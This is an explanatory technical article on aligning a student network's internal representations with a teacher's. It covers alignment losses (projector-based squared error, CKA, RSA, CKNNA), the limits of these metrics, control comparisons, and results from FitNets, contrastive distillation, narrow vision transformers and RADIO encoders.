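# Training one network to match another network's representation geometry

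## What is matched, and how the match becomes part of training

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. For each input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer, so a thousand images give a thousand points. The pattern of similarities and distances among those points is the layer's representation geometry. A network that sorts animals from vehicles will usually put the animal points in one region and the vehicle points in another. The task constrains the arrangement of points within each region much less, and two networks with the same error rate can differ considerably there.

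Researchers can also shape this geometry directly. They train one network, the student, on its own task and add a penalty for any mismatch between its activations and those of a second system, the teacher. The teacher may be a larger network, a network of a different design, a vision model pretrained on a huge set of images, a set of brain recordings, or a model of people's judgements about which things are alike. The teacher normally stays fixed during training. Researchers usually hope the student will learn faster or become more accurate than it would alone. In neuroscience and psychology, a closer match can be the goal itself.

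*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, sorts work on such matches by three aims: measuring how similar two systems are, bringing them into a shared space, and making them more similar by changing at least one of them. Training a student to match a teacher falls under the third aim but takes most of its formulas from the first, since many alignment losses are similarity scores converted so that higher similarity gives a lower loss. It also overlaps with knowledge distillation, which in its basic form trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities but not its inner layers.

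Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information a layer contains. They freeze the network, record the layer's activations for many inputs, and train a linear classifier on those activations. If the classifier can separate cats from dogs, the layer encodes that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe measures what information is available in a layer, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

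### The combined loss

Nearly every method has the same outer form:

total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss

The task loss is the loss the student would minimize without alignment, such as the cross-entropy between its predictions and the correct labels. The alignment loss is zero when student and teacher match in the chosen sense and grows with the mismatch. Each training step adds the gradients of the two losses, so both affect the update to every weight below the matched layer. The coefficient λ scales the alignment loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at a very large λ training mainly makes the student match the teacher, reducing the task loss only as far as the match allows.

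Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because the alignment losses have different scales. A squared error grows with the length of the teacher's vectors, while a cosine or CKA loss (both defined below) has a fixed range. *Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) adds a term of 1 − CKA for each matched layer with no coefficient, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so twenty matched layers could contribute up to 20 at the start of training, while the cross-entropy of a uniform guess over the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, is about 6.9.

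Besides λ, anyone who builds such a method has to decide four things: which teacher, which layers, which distance, and for how long.

A trained teacher's representations reflect both its training data and the bias of its architecture. A randomly initialized teacher's representations reflect only the architectural bias, so some experiments use untrained teachers to transfer that bias alone.

Student and teacher seldom have the same depth, so their layers have to be paired up. Subramaniam and colleagues spread the teacher's layers evenly over the student's. When the teacher is ResNet-18, a small convolutional image network, and the student is a 50-layer fully connected network, they match the teacher's convolutional layers to every second or third student layer. They report that matching more layers gave stronger results. Other methods match a single layer and rely on the task objective to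 train the rest of the student.

The alignment term can stay on for the whole run or stop partway. Subramaniam and colleagues also disconnect the teacher early in some runs, and take the outcome as evidence that fully connected networks have better starting points than the usual random ones. The term may well help early in training and hinder it later, which a run with a constant λ cannot show.

The choice of distance takes longer to explain, because it decides what "the same geometry" means in the first place.

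### Matching vectors one at a time

Write xᵢ for the teacher's vector for input i and yᵢ for the student's. Point-wise matching compares these two vectors directly, input by input, or patch by patch when each vector describes a small square of an image. The two common forms are squared error and cosine:

Σᵢ ‖P(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Σᵢ [1 − cos(P(yᵢ), xᵢ)]

Squared error penalizes any difference in direction or length, while the cosine form penalizes only the angle. P is the projector, a small trainable map from the student's feature space to the teacher's that is usually discarded after training. A map like this is necessary whenever the widths differ, because a vector of 1,024 numbers can't be subtracted from a vector of 384. FitNets (2015), an early method for training thin, deep image classifiers, used the squared-error form. REPA, a method for training image generators against the features of a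 vision encoder, uses the cosine form.

Without a projector, squared error reaches zero only when the student reproduces every teacher vector exactly, including the order of the units. This is a strict requirement because the order is arbitrary. Two copies of one architecture that start from different random weights can learn much the same thing with their units in a different order.

With a projector the demand becomes far weaker. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, catalogued which changes to a representation leave each similarity measure unmoved, and their entry for linear regression covers this case. Put the student's vectors in the rows of a matrix Y and the teacher's in the rows of X, both with their column means subtracted. The quality of the best linear fit from student to teacher is

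R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Now replace Y by YA, where A is any invertible matrix. The best B becomes A⁻¹B, the prediction comes out the same, and so does R². A linear projector therefore absorbs rotations, reorderings of units, stretches along some directions and shears. Whichever of these the student has relative to the teacher, the loss at the best projector does not register it.

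How much a point-wise loss constrains the student depends heavily on the projector, which methods sections tend to describe only briefly. If the student's layer is wider than the teacher's, the projector can give zero weight to some directions, and the loss then does not constrain the student along them. If the student's layer is narrower, a linear projector cannot recover more dimensions than the student has, so some error usually remains. With a nonlinear projector of a few layers, the student only needs to carry enough information for a small network to compute the teacher's features. In the limit of a very powerful projector, almost any student that maps different inputs to different representations could satisfy the loss.

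All of this concerns the minimum of the loss, but training approaches that minimum gradually. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, gradient descent fits the directions of largest variance first and the small ones late. If a student stored one of the teacher's features at a tiny amplitude, a jointly trained projector would be slow to recover it, and enlarging the feature in the student may reduce the loss faster. So in practice a projector loss probably does pull the student's geometry somewhat towards the teacher's, but this isn't guaranteed, and the size of the effect needs to be measured in each case.

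### Matching the relations among vectors

Relational matching describes each system by how its own points relate to one another, then compares the two descriptions instead of comparing vectors directly. Each description is a table with one row and one column per input, so the two layers can have different widths and the method needs no projector.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers might compare 200 voxels with 4,000 artificial units. RSA, as described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), represents a brain region or a model by the matrix of distances between its response patterns to a set of stimuli, and tests a model by comparing its matrix with the brain's. The comparison is usually a correlation over all pairs of stimuli, either of the distances themselves (Pearson) or of their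 ranks (Spearman). The training loss is 1 minus that correlation, computed with either Pearson correlation or a smooth substitute for the ranks.

The match can also be based on inner products. The teacher's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains the inner product of every pair of teacher vectors, and YYᵀ does the same for the student. The simplest relational loss is ‖YYᵀ − XXᵀ‖². Rotating or reflecting all the student's vectors together doesn't change this loss, because it preserves their inner products, but the loss does penalize a student whose vectors are all twice as long as the teacher's.

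Centered kernel alignment (CKA) removes that dependence on scale. In its linear form, for centred X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², is written as a comparison of features, and Kornblith and colleagues use the identity that it equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two Gram matrices. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, flattened into vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 − CKA. (*Training the Untrainable* reverses the scale in one sentence, giving 0 for identical representations, but its loss is correct.) Other kernels can replace the inner product. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, a bell-shaped function of distance whose bandwidth σ sets how local the comparison is.

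Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and overall scale, but not every invertible linear map. They prove that a measure that ignores all such maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, regardless of how the points are arranged. For the same reason, an unregularized linear projector can fit any target when there are fewer inputs than student dimensions. This is a concern with a few hundred stimuli from a brain-scanning study, but not with a million images.

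*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) introduced CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment), which narrows CKA to local structure. CKNNA multiplies corresponding entries of the two centred similarity matrices and sums the products only over pairs (i, j) where j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both systems. It then divides this sum by the square root of the product of each system's score with itself, as in CKA. When k covers the whole set, CKNNA equals CKA. The score depends on k, so a CKNNA figure means little without its k. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found on one dataset that the score rises steadily with k, although the ranking of model pairs hardly changes.

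These measures run roughly from strict to loose, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders them by how much of the distance matrix each one depends on. Linear CKA depends on the distances up to a common factor, and a Pearson correlation of distances also ignores a constant added to all of them. Measures that use only the order of the distances are looser, and those that use only each point's set of near neighbours are looser still. Any change that keeps the order of all distances also keeps every neighbour set, but it can lower CKA. The table lists what each measure still allows the student to change at a perfect score.

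| Alignment loss | What stays free in the student |
|---|---|
| Squared error, no projector | Nothing |
| Cosine, no projector | The length of each vector |
| Squared error, linear projector | Any invertible linear map; anything in directions the projector gives no weight |
| Difference of centred Gram matrices | Rotation, reflection, a common shift |
| 1 − linear CKA | The same, and overall scale |
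| 1 − Pearson correlation of distances (RSA) | The same, and a constant added to all distances |
| 1 − rank correlation of distances (RSA) | Any change that keeps the order of the distances |
| 1 − CKNNA at small k | Most of the arrangement beyond near neighbours |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows why the lower rows matter. It compared vision and language models and found that they agree on which points are neighbours at every k tested. However, CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel showed no agreement above chance on how close those neighbours are.

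Relational losses compare images with each other, so a full Gram matrix would need all the images at once. In training, the matrix covers only the current minibatch, perhaps a few hundred images, and the student gets no signal about pairs that never share a batch. Point-wise losses such as squared error avoid this problem because they can be computed for each image separately. The usual formula for CKA is also biased at small batch sizes. For example, if two layers have independent random features and are much wider than the batch is large, all pairs of inputs are nearly orthogonal in each layer. The two centred Gram matrices are then almost proportional to each other, and CKA is close to 1 although the layers share nothing. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages an unbiased estimator over minibatches, which makes the value independent of batch size. If training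 uses the usual formula with small batches, part of the score is likely to reflect this bias rather than similarity between the networks.

### Three inputs, worked through

These losses can give different values for the same student, as a small example shows. Suppose the teacher's vectors for three inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). They sum to zero, so they are already centred.

Suppose the first student has learned the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (1, −1). The squared errors for the three inputs are 2, 2 and 4. Their sum is 8, twice the 4 that a student would get by outputting zeros for everything. Yet every distance and inner product is the same as the teacher's, so CKA and any RSA score are both 1.

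The second student doubles the teacher's first coordinate, giving (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, −1). Its squared error is 2. A linear projector that halves the first coordinate reduces this to 0. For CKA, the matrix YᵀX has rows (4, 2) and (1, 2), whose squared entries sum to 25. The norms of XᵀX and YᵀY are √10 and √76, so CKA = 25/√760, or about 0.91. The third input is √5 from each of the other two in the teacher, but √17 from the first and √8 from the second in this student. The Pearson correlation between the teacher's and student's three pairwise distances is about 0.74.

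| | Rotated student | Stretched student |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no projector | 8 | 2 |
| Squared error, best linear projector | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.91 |
| RSA, Pearson on distances | 1 | 0.74 |

Squared error without a projector is lower for the stretched student, the relational scores are better for the rotated one, and squared error with a projector is zero for both. As the stretch factor grows beyond two, CKA falls towards 5/(2√10), about 0.79, while the projected error stays at zero.

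A loss with a free projector makes the teacher's features recoverable from the student, but it does not force the student to adopt the teacher's geometry. If a student trained through a projector improves, the improvement may come from the information it now carries rather than from its geometry. Only a relational measurement on the student's own features can show whether the geometry changed.

### High scores without the same function

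It would be convenient if the relational scores were then the trustworthy ones. A third student shows the trouble. Let it output (½, ½), (½, ½) and (−1, −1), so that the first two inputs land on the same point. No later layer can ever separate them again. Its CKA with the teacher is 3/√10, or about 0.95, higher than that of the stretched student, from which a linear map could restore everything. The Pearson version of RSA gives a perfect 1, since this student's distances are the teacher's after a rescaling and a constant shift. (With three inputs that is easy to arrange; with many it is not.)

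CKA can stay high even when a representation loses a low-variance principal component. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a representation's points vary, sorted from most variance to least. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that replacing one component with noise of the same variance lowers CKA by roughly that component's share of the *squared* variances. If two components have 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise erases whatever the smaller one encoded, CKA is still about 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. Normalized Bures similarity, a close relative of CKA that sums the variances without squaring them, is 0.90. The angular Procrustes score, which is based on the angle that remains after rotating one set of points to fit the other as well as possible, is about 0.71.

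The same group then tested how high a similarity score can rise when the data being scored lacks the information in the recordings. They took recordings from five experiments on monkeys, generated random noise of the same shape, and used gradient descent to alter the noise, with no network or task involved, until its similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum. During this process they trained linear decoders on the noise to see whether it encoded what the recordings encode, such as whether the animal had to attend to colour or to motion. On recordings from the frontal eye field, noise optimized for CKA or plain linear regression scored close to 1, but decoding stayed below the level of the real data. Angular Procrustes did better, but the score it needed varied by dataset. A score above 0.5 might be enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. When Cloos and colleagues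 optimized two scores jointly on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score required a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

Unlike that noise, a student in training also has a task loss, which encourages it to encode task variables regardless of the alignment term. But the experiment shows that a high CKA does not by itself ensure that the student encodes the teacher's information.

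Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed the CKA between a network's layers while holding its function fixed. They took a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further with two loss terms. One kept its outputs close to the original outputs, and the other pulled the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all pairs of layers and 85.4% when they lowered it. They also made the table of layer-by-layer similarities form pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. When they trained wide ResNet-34 networks to match the similarity table of a thin one, accuracies were between 93.2% and 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% before.

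When Davari and colleagues plotted the altered last layer, they saw that the optimizer had moved a batch of points from a single class far away from everything else. Their theory predicts this, because linear CKA is so sensitive to a few distant points that shifting a subset of the data, or in the extreme a single point, can change its value almost arbitrarily. In principle, a student trained with a CKA-based alignment loss could lower the loss in the same way. The experiments changed similarities between layers of one network rather than between a student and a separate teacher, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic shifts. Still, a falling alignment loss is weak evidence that the student has learned to compute the way the teacher does.

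Low CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two cubes in a thousand dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points within each cube didn't change and the cubes stayed separable, yet CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. They also moved a subset of the points in the last hidden layer of a real classifier, without crossing the class boundaries. CKA fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

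Part of the difficulty is that "function" can mean more than one thing. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* compares similarity scores with the effects of ablation, the removal of parts of a network. All the scores it tests follow changes in what a linear decoder can read from a layer more closely than changes in the network's performance. This suggests that similarity scores mostly reflect the information available in a layer rather than the information the network uses.

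The choice of inputs can also inflate a score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a paper on the ICLR 2026 conference site, argues that when the test images span many categories, the split into categories dominates CKA, which then measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. It finds the tightest alignment among the models with the least capacity, and it finds disagreement within the category when the images are restricted to dog breeds. If a student learns from labels, its CKA with a competent teacher will therefore rise during training even at λ = 0, because it is learning the same labels. The effect of the alignment term is how much further CKA rises when the term is switched on, preferably measured within categories.

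### Comparisons that isolate the borrowed geometry

If a student trained with an alignment term beats the same student trained without one, the teacher's geometry may have helped. The improvement could also come from extra gradients at the student's middle layers, a constraint that limits overfitting, more computation per step, or the time a researcher usually spends tuning λ. Four comparisons help separate these explanations, but each has its own flaw.

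The first control replaces the trained teacher with an untrained one of the same architecture. This keeps the extra loss, gradients and computation but removes the teacher's learned knowledge. Subramaniam and colleagues include this comparison. If the gain survives, what the teacher had learned was not responsible for it. The teacher's geometry still might be, because a random convolutional network already tends to place similar images near each other. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained and random networks on CIFAR-10, even though the filters looked nothing alike. At early layers, an untrained teacher may therefore be a close substitute for the trained one, at least as measured by CKA, which would make it a poor control.

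Shuffled targets are a stricter test. Each input is paired with the teacher's vector for a different input, which preserves the targets' lengths, spread and principal components and removes only their correspondence to the inputs. Shi and colleagues use random re-pairings of this kind to find the chance level of a similarity score, which is worth doing before interpreting any CKA value. If the targets are reshuffled at every training step, a squared-error loss trains the projector to output the average target. The pressure on the student then fades, so the control is little more than switching the alignment term off. With one fixed shuffle, the student has to memorize arbitrary pairings, which may harm it and make the real teacher look good by contrast. Shuffling within each class is probably the most informative version, because it keeps the label information and destroys only the finer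 arrangement, which is what most claims about borrowed geometry concern.

Any decent regularizer might have done as well. Weight decay, stronger data augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout all limit overfitting without a teacher. For a fair comparison, they should get as many tuning runs as λ got, and the same computation. Equal computation can mean many more training steps for the baseline, because running the teacher adds computation to each step. A student's training step alone takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A frozen teacher of equal size adds one more, which increases the computation by a third. If the teacher is ten times the size and its features can't be computed once and stored, each step takes more than four times the computation, so a baseline that runs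 for the same number of steps gets less than a quarter as much.

The last comparison is between students trained to convergence, which shows whether alignment improves the final result or only speeds up training. If the aligned student reaches 70% accuracy in half the steps but both students level off at 76%, alignment has only shortened training. Stopping the same runs early would make the aligned student look better. A paper therefore needs to report both the number of steps to a fixed score and the score at which each curve flattens. Subramaniam and colleagues say they neither tuned carefully nor trained to convergence, since they wanted to know whether networks that normally fail to train would train at all. Their design suits that question, but it cannot settle whether the aligned network ends up better than a well-tuned one trained to convergence.

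## Image classifiers trained to copy a larger network's features

Researchers first used feature matching to shrink image classifiers. Large networks are accurate but slow to run, and small ones trained on labels alone are usually less accurate. Researchers hoped to close part of that gap by using a trained large network as a teacher for a small one, the student. The baseline for these methods is output distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. It divides both networks' raw scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them to probabilities, so that the teacher's small probabilities, such as that of "fox" for a photo of a cat, carry more weight in the loss.

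Output distillation needs no projector and no pairing of layers, so matching hidden features has to earn its extra cost.

### Starting from a middle layer

In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) set out to train student networks that were thinner but deeper than their teacher. Such networks were hard to train at the time. When networks were limited to 30 million multiplications per image, the team could not train one with more than five layers using labels alone.

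Their method has two stages. First they take the output of a middle layer of the teacher, which they call a hint, and attach a small convolutional projector to a middle layer of the student. They train the projector and the student's layers up to that point to minimize the squared error between the projector's output and the hint, without using labels. They then drop the projector and train the whole student by output distillation, gradually lowering the weight on the teacher's probabilities from 4 to 1. Because they never train on the alignment loss and the task loss together, the hint only changes the student's weights at the start of ordinary distillation.

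On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, most of the students beat their teacher:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Multiplications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 9M | 725M | 90.18% |
| FitNet 1 | 11 | 250K | 30M | 89.01% |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 862K | 108M | 91.06% |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 1.6M | 392M | 91.10% |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | 2.5M | 382M | 91.61% |

On CIFAR-100, the 19-layer student reached 64.96% accuracy and the teacher 63.54%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the hints, because the students are also much deeper than the teacher, so a better comparison is with the same student trained without a hint. On handwritten digits, a student with 8% of the teacher's parameters had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels, 0.65% with output distillation, and 0.51% with hints as well. Most of that improvement came from output distillation, and adding hints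 reduced the number of errors by 14 on the 10,000 test images. On a task of telling faces from other image patches, hints cut the error rate of a very small student from 4.58% to 2.55%, but that of a larger student only from 1.95% to 1.85%.

The clearest benefit of hints was that they made deeper students trainable. Under the 30-million budget, output distillation could train networks of up to seven layers, and hints raised the limit to 13. Romero and colleagues also tested whether labels could replace the hint. The 19-layer student reached 88.2% with label supervision at its hidden layers, against 91.61% with the teacher's hint, and several other label-based schemes failed to train it. So extra gradients in the middle of the network do not explain the whole gain. The researchers did not try hints from an untrained teacher. Residual connections, which appeared a year later, made far deeper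 networks trainable from labels alone, and this benefit has mattered less since.

### Other things to match

Later methods changed the target. In attention transfer, due to Zagoruyko and Komodakis, the student learns to match a map of where the teacher's layer responds strongly. The map's value at each position in an image is the sum of the squared activations over all channels. The student and teacher layers can therefore have different numbers of channels, but their maps must have the same height and width. Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, call this a significant limitation because it requires student and teacher to have very similar architectures.

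Relational distillation computes the distance between every pair of student vectors in a minibatch, divides it by the batch's average distance, and penalizes differences from the teacher's values. A second term penalizes differences in the angles of the triangles formed by every three vectors. Neither term changes if all the student's vectors are rotated or scaled uniformly. Similarity-preserving distillation takes the minibatch's Gram matrix, scales each row to unit length, and matches it to the teacher's by squared error. This is close to a CKA loss without the centring. Unlike FitNets, both methods constrain the student's geometry directly.

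Tian, Krishnan and Isola took a different route and asked only that the student's vector for an image be recognizable as belonging with the teacher's vector for the same image. They map both vectors linearly into a shared space and scale them to unit length. A scoring function h, computed from their inner product, estimates the probability that the two came from the same image. For each matching pair, training also supplies N mismatched pairs, drawn from a memory of features from earlier batches. The loss rewards a high h for matching pairs and a low h for the others. They show that

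I(T; S) ≥ log N + E[log h(T, S)]

where I(T; S) is the mutual information between teacher and student vectors, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the average runs over matching pairs. A better score therefore guarantees more shared information, up to a ceiling that rises with N. It does not guarantee the same arrangement. Once h can pick out the right partner for every image, the loss has little left to say about how far apart the images should lie.

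The same work compared 12 distillation methods. The contrastive method, which the paper introduced, ranked first overall, and plain output distillation ranked second. The other methods that match hidden features therefore ranked below one that ignores hidden layers, though some may still beat it for particular pairs of networks. Tian, Krishnan and Isola report a 57% advantage for the contrastive method over output distillation, but this is a ratio of gains. For each pair of networks, they divided the contrastive method's extra accuracy over output distillation by the accuracy output distillation had added over training on labels alone, then averaged the results. Where output distillation adds 2 points, a 57% advantage means about 1.1 more.

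Output distillation has also had failures. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not get it to help on ImageNet. The paper's remedy was to stop the teacher's training early and to turn off distillation near the end of the student's training so that the student could fit the labels better. That fits the suspicion that a teacher can help the student early in training and hinder it later. *Complementary Relation Contrastive Distillation* (2021) reported that researchers still had not agreed on what kind of knowledge a distillation method needs to preserve.

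### Better students that are poor copies

If a student improves because it acquires the teacher's knowledge, then students that match the teacher more closely should perform better. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this for output distillation in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They measured generalization, which is the student's accuracy on new images, separately from fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Their main measure of fidelity was how often the two networks choose the same class.

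Two accurate networks agree on many images even if neither copied the other, so a student's fidelity to its teacher can be misleading. Stanton and colleagues therefore proposed using the same procedure to distill a second student from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement reflects accuracy rather than copying.

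Copying worked in the first experiment. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and its test accuracy was about 85%. The student had the same architecture. With enough training images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate than the teacher.

When Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 to copy an identical ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the student became more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it copied the teacher imperfectly. Adding generated images to the training set increased fidelity, the student's agreement with the teacher, but reduced accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, considerably more accurate than a single student, fidelity and accuracy rose together, although accuracy rose only slightly and a large gap in fidelity remained. They also saw low fidelity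 with VGG networks, on ImageNet and in a text classification task. It occurred even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so lack of capacity cannot be the main cause. They point instead to the difficulty of the optimization, and their students often disagreed with the teacher even on the training images.

These experiments concern matching outputs, which constrains a student more than matching hidden features does. A student could match a teacher's middle layer perfectly and still be more accurate than the teacher, because the student has its own later layers. Even so, a student can gain accuracy without copying the teacher closely, and the experiments showed this most clearly when the teacher had little accuracy advantage. A feature-matching paper that reports only higher accuracy has not shown that the student adopted the teacher's features. It also needs to report how well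 the student matched those features on new images, and whether students that matched them better were more accurate.

### Why feature matching fails for narrow vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token, whose entries are called channels. Matching features works well enough between transformers of similar size, but it has often helped little or even hurt when the student is much narrower than the teacher. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) offers an explanation based mainly on a teacher called CaiT-S24. For each image, this teacher's last layer produces a 196 by 384 matrix, with one row per token and one column per channel.

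Individually, these matrices are easy to compress. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in channel space that best reconstruct each image's matrix. For about 99% of images, 61 directions capture 95% of the energy (the sum of the squared entries). DeiT-Tiny, the student in the main experiments, has 192 channels, which looks like more than enough.

But the 61 directions differ from image to image. A linear projector from 192 to 384 channels is the same for every image, so its outputs all lie in one fixed subspace of at most 192 dimensions. Tian, Xu and Li ran a principal component analysis on the tokens of 1,000 images together and found that a shared subspace needs 302 of the 384 dimensions to keep 95% of the energy for about 99% of images. They describe the subspace as rotating from image to image. The gap is wider in ViT-Large, a larger network, where a single image needs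 39 dimensions and a shared subspace needs 694 of 1,024.

By the same measurements, 167 shared dimensions keep 80% of the energy for nearly every image, and 247 keep 90%. A student with 192 channels could therefore match well over three-quarters of the energy in the teacher's features, even on difficult images. The alignment loss can't reach zero, but it's unclear why matching the part the student can reproduce should help so little.

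The second half of Tian, Xu and Li's explanation is that each token spreads its energy over most of its channels, so a student with half as many channels cannot hold the teacher's code. To measure the spread, they treat a token's channels as a sequence, take the Fourier transform, and count the frequency bins needed to reach a given share of the energy. In every model, reaching 90% of the energy takes about 90% of the bins. This measure does not support the claim, because a token with all its energy in a single channel has a perfectly flat Fourier spectrum and would give the same result. They also shuffled the order of the channels 100 times and found that the curves hardly moved. But a random order produces a flat spectrum on average for almost any vector, so this check shows only that the original order was no smoother than a random one. The first half of the explanation, the rotating subspace,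 has better support.

They tested two changes to the student. The first, Lift, adds a linear projector from 192 to 384 channels after the last layer and keeps it after training, so the classifier uses the projected features. This increases the parameter count by 4.65%. The second, WideLast, widens the student's final transformer block to 384 channels, which increases the parameter count by 26.6%. Unlike a fixed projector, a wider block can apply a different transformation to each image.

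All students trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The table gives their accuracies with CaiT-S24 as the teacher. SpectralKD is an earlier loss that compares the frequency spectra of features.

| Training signal besides labels | Plain DeiT-Tiny | Lift | WideLast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.86% | 75.41% | 75.54% |
| Features, SpectralKD | 75.07% | 76.40% | 76.53% |
| Features, squared error | not reported | 76.61% | 77.15% |
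| Outputs | not reported | 77.23% | 77.88% |
| Outputs and features, best | not reported | 77.53% | 78.23% |

Accuracy rises from 74.86% to 77.53% with Lift and to 78.23% with WideLast. For Lift, the new architecture adds 0.55 points without any teacher, output distillation adds 1.82, and feature matching adds the last 0.30. The corresponding gains for WideLast are 0.68, 2.34 and 0.35. Feature matching thus contributes the least in both cases, and its contribution is fragile. With Lift and a squared-error loss, lowering the weight of the feature term from 0.3 to 0.2 gave 77.15%, slightly below output distillation alone. The comparison also lacks a plain DeiT-Tiny trained with output distillation, so these results don't show how much of the gain from output distillation required the new architecture.

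Tian, Xu and Li take the gains without a teacher as proof that the narrow last layer is a real bottleneck and not an artefact of distillation. They may be right, but this weakens the claim about copying. If a wider last layer helps a student that has never seen a teacher, part of its benefit is unrelated to holding the teacher's code, so each modified student should be compared with the same student trained without a teacher. In that comparison, SpectralKD adds 0.21 points to the plain student but 0.99 to each modified one. A control that spreads slightly more parameters than WideLast evenly over all layers gains 0.46. This supports part of the claim, since feature matching seems to work better when the last layer is wide, and the extra parameters alone don't explain the difference.

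Lift is odd evidence for the theory, however, because its projector and the classifier after it are both linear. Together they amount to a single linear classifier on the original 192 channels, so the modified student can't compute anything the plain one couldn't. Its projected features also still lie in one fixed subspace of at most 192 dimensions, and Tian, Xu and Li acknowledge that Lift leaves the rotation problem unsolved. If feature matching starts to work anyway, the size of the subspace was probably not the main obstacle. Lift may help because the classifier now uses the same features that the alignment loss shapes, whereas a projector discarded after training can do much of the matching itself. The classifier's input also matters. With Lift and no teacher, a classifier that used a special classification token, as DeiT normally does, reached only 74.60%, which is below the plain student.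 The gain to 75.41% appeared when the classifier used the average of all patch tokens.

Results with other teachers were worse. Using SpectralKD with DeiT-Small, which is also 384 channels wide, lowered the plain student's accuracy to 74.52%. Squared-error matching to the same teacher brought WideLast to 75.66%, only 0.12 points above WideLast alone. A teacher pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did more harm, cutting the plain student's accuracy to 74.10% at a very small weight on the feature term and to 71.72% at 0.2, the weight used with CaiT-S24. The wider students did better, with WideLast reaching 76.59% at a weight of 0.005, but Lift fell below 75% at 0.2. Tian, Xu and Li suggest, without settling the question, that ImageNet-1K images may occupy only part of the space this teacher learned, so that a strong match over-constrains the student.

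The last layers of four ResNets show the same rotation, which further complicates the explanation. Tian, Xu and Li note that common pairs of ResNets have last layers of equal width, which may be why matching has worked better with convolutional networks. In their test, a ResNet-18 gained 0.38 points from a teacher of equal width and 0.15 from one four times as wide. Differences this small are only weak evidence that width is the reason, as they acknowledge.

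### Encoders trained on several teachers' features

Some recent vision encoders are strong evidence that feature matching can work well. These encoders, which their developers call agglomerative, learn mainly by matching the features of several large pretrained models at once. *GRAFT* (2026) traces the approach to AM-RADIO, a 2024 model from the line now called RADIO.

The student is a single vision transformer that produces one or more summary tokens for the image and a token for each patch. Each teacher t has its own projector, which *RADSeg* (2025) describes as a nonlinear two-layer network in RADIO. *RADIO1D* (2026) writes the total loss as Σₜ λₜLₜ, a weighted sum of the mismatches with all the teachers. There is no separate classification loss.

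*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a version released in January 2026. Its three teachers are SigLIP2, which learned from images and their captions; DINOv3, which learned from images alone; and SAM3, which outlines objects. The larger of the two students has 631 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 6.7 billion in DINOv3-7B. In the table, zero-shot accuracy comes from comparing an image's vector with vectors for the class names, and nearest-neighbour accuracy comes from the labels of similar images. ADE20K and VOC test segmentation, while NAVI and SPair test whether features identify matching points in different pictures.

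| | C-RADIOv4-H | SigLIP2-g | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 631M | 1,164M | 6,716M |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 83.09 | 84.75 | not reported |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 86.59 | 86.39 | 85.42 |
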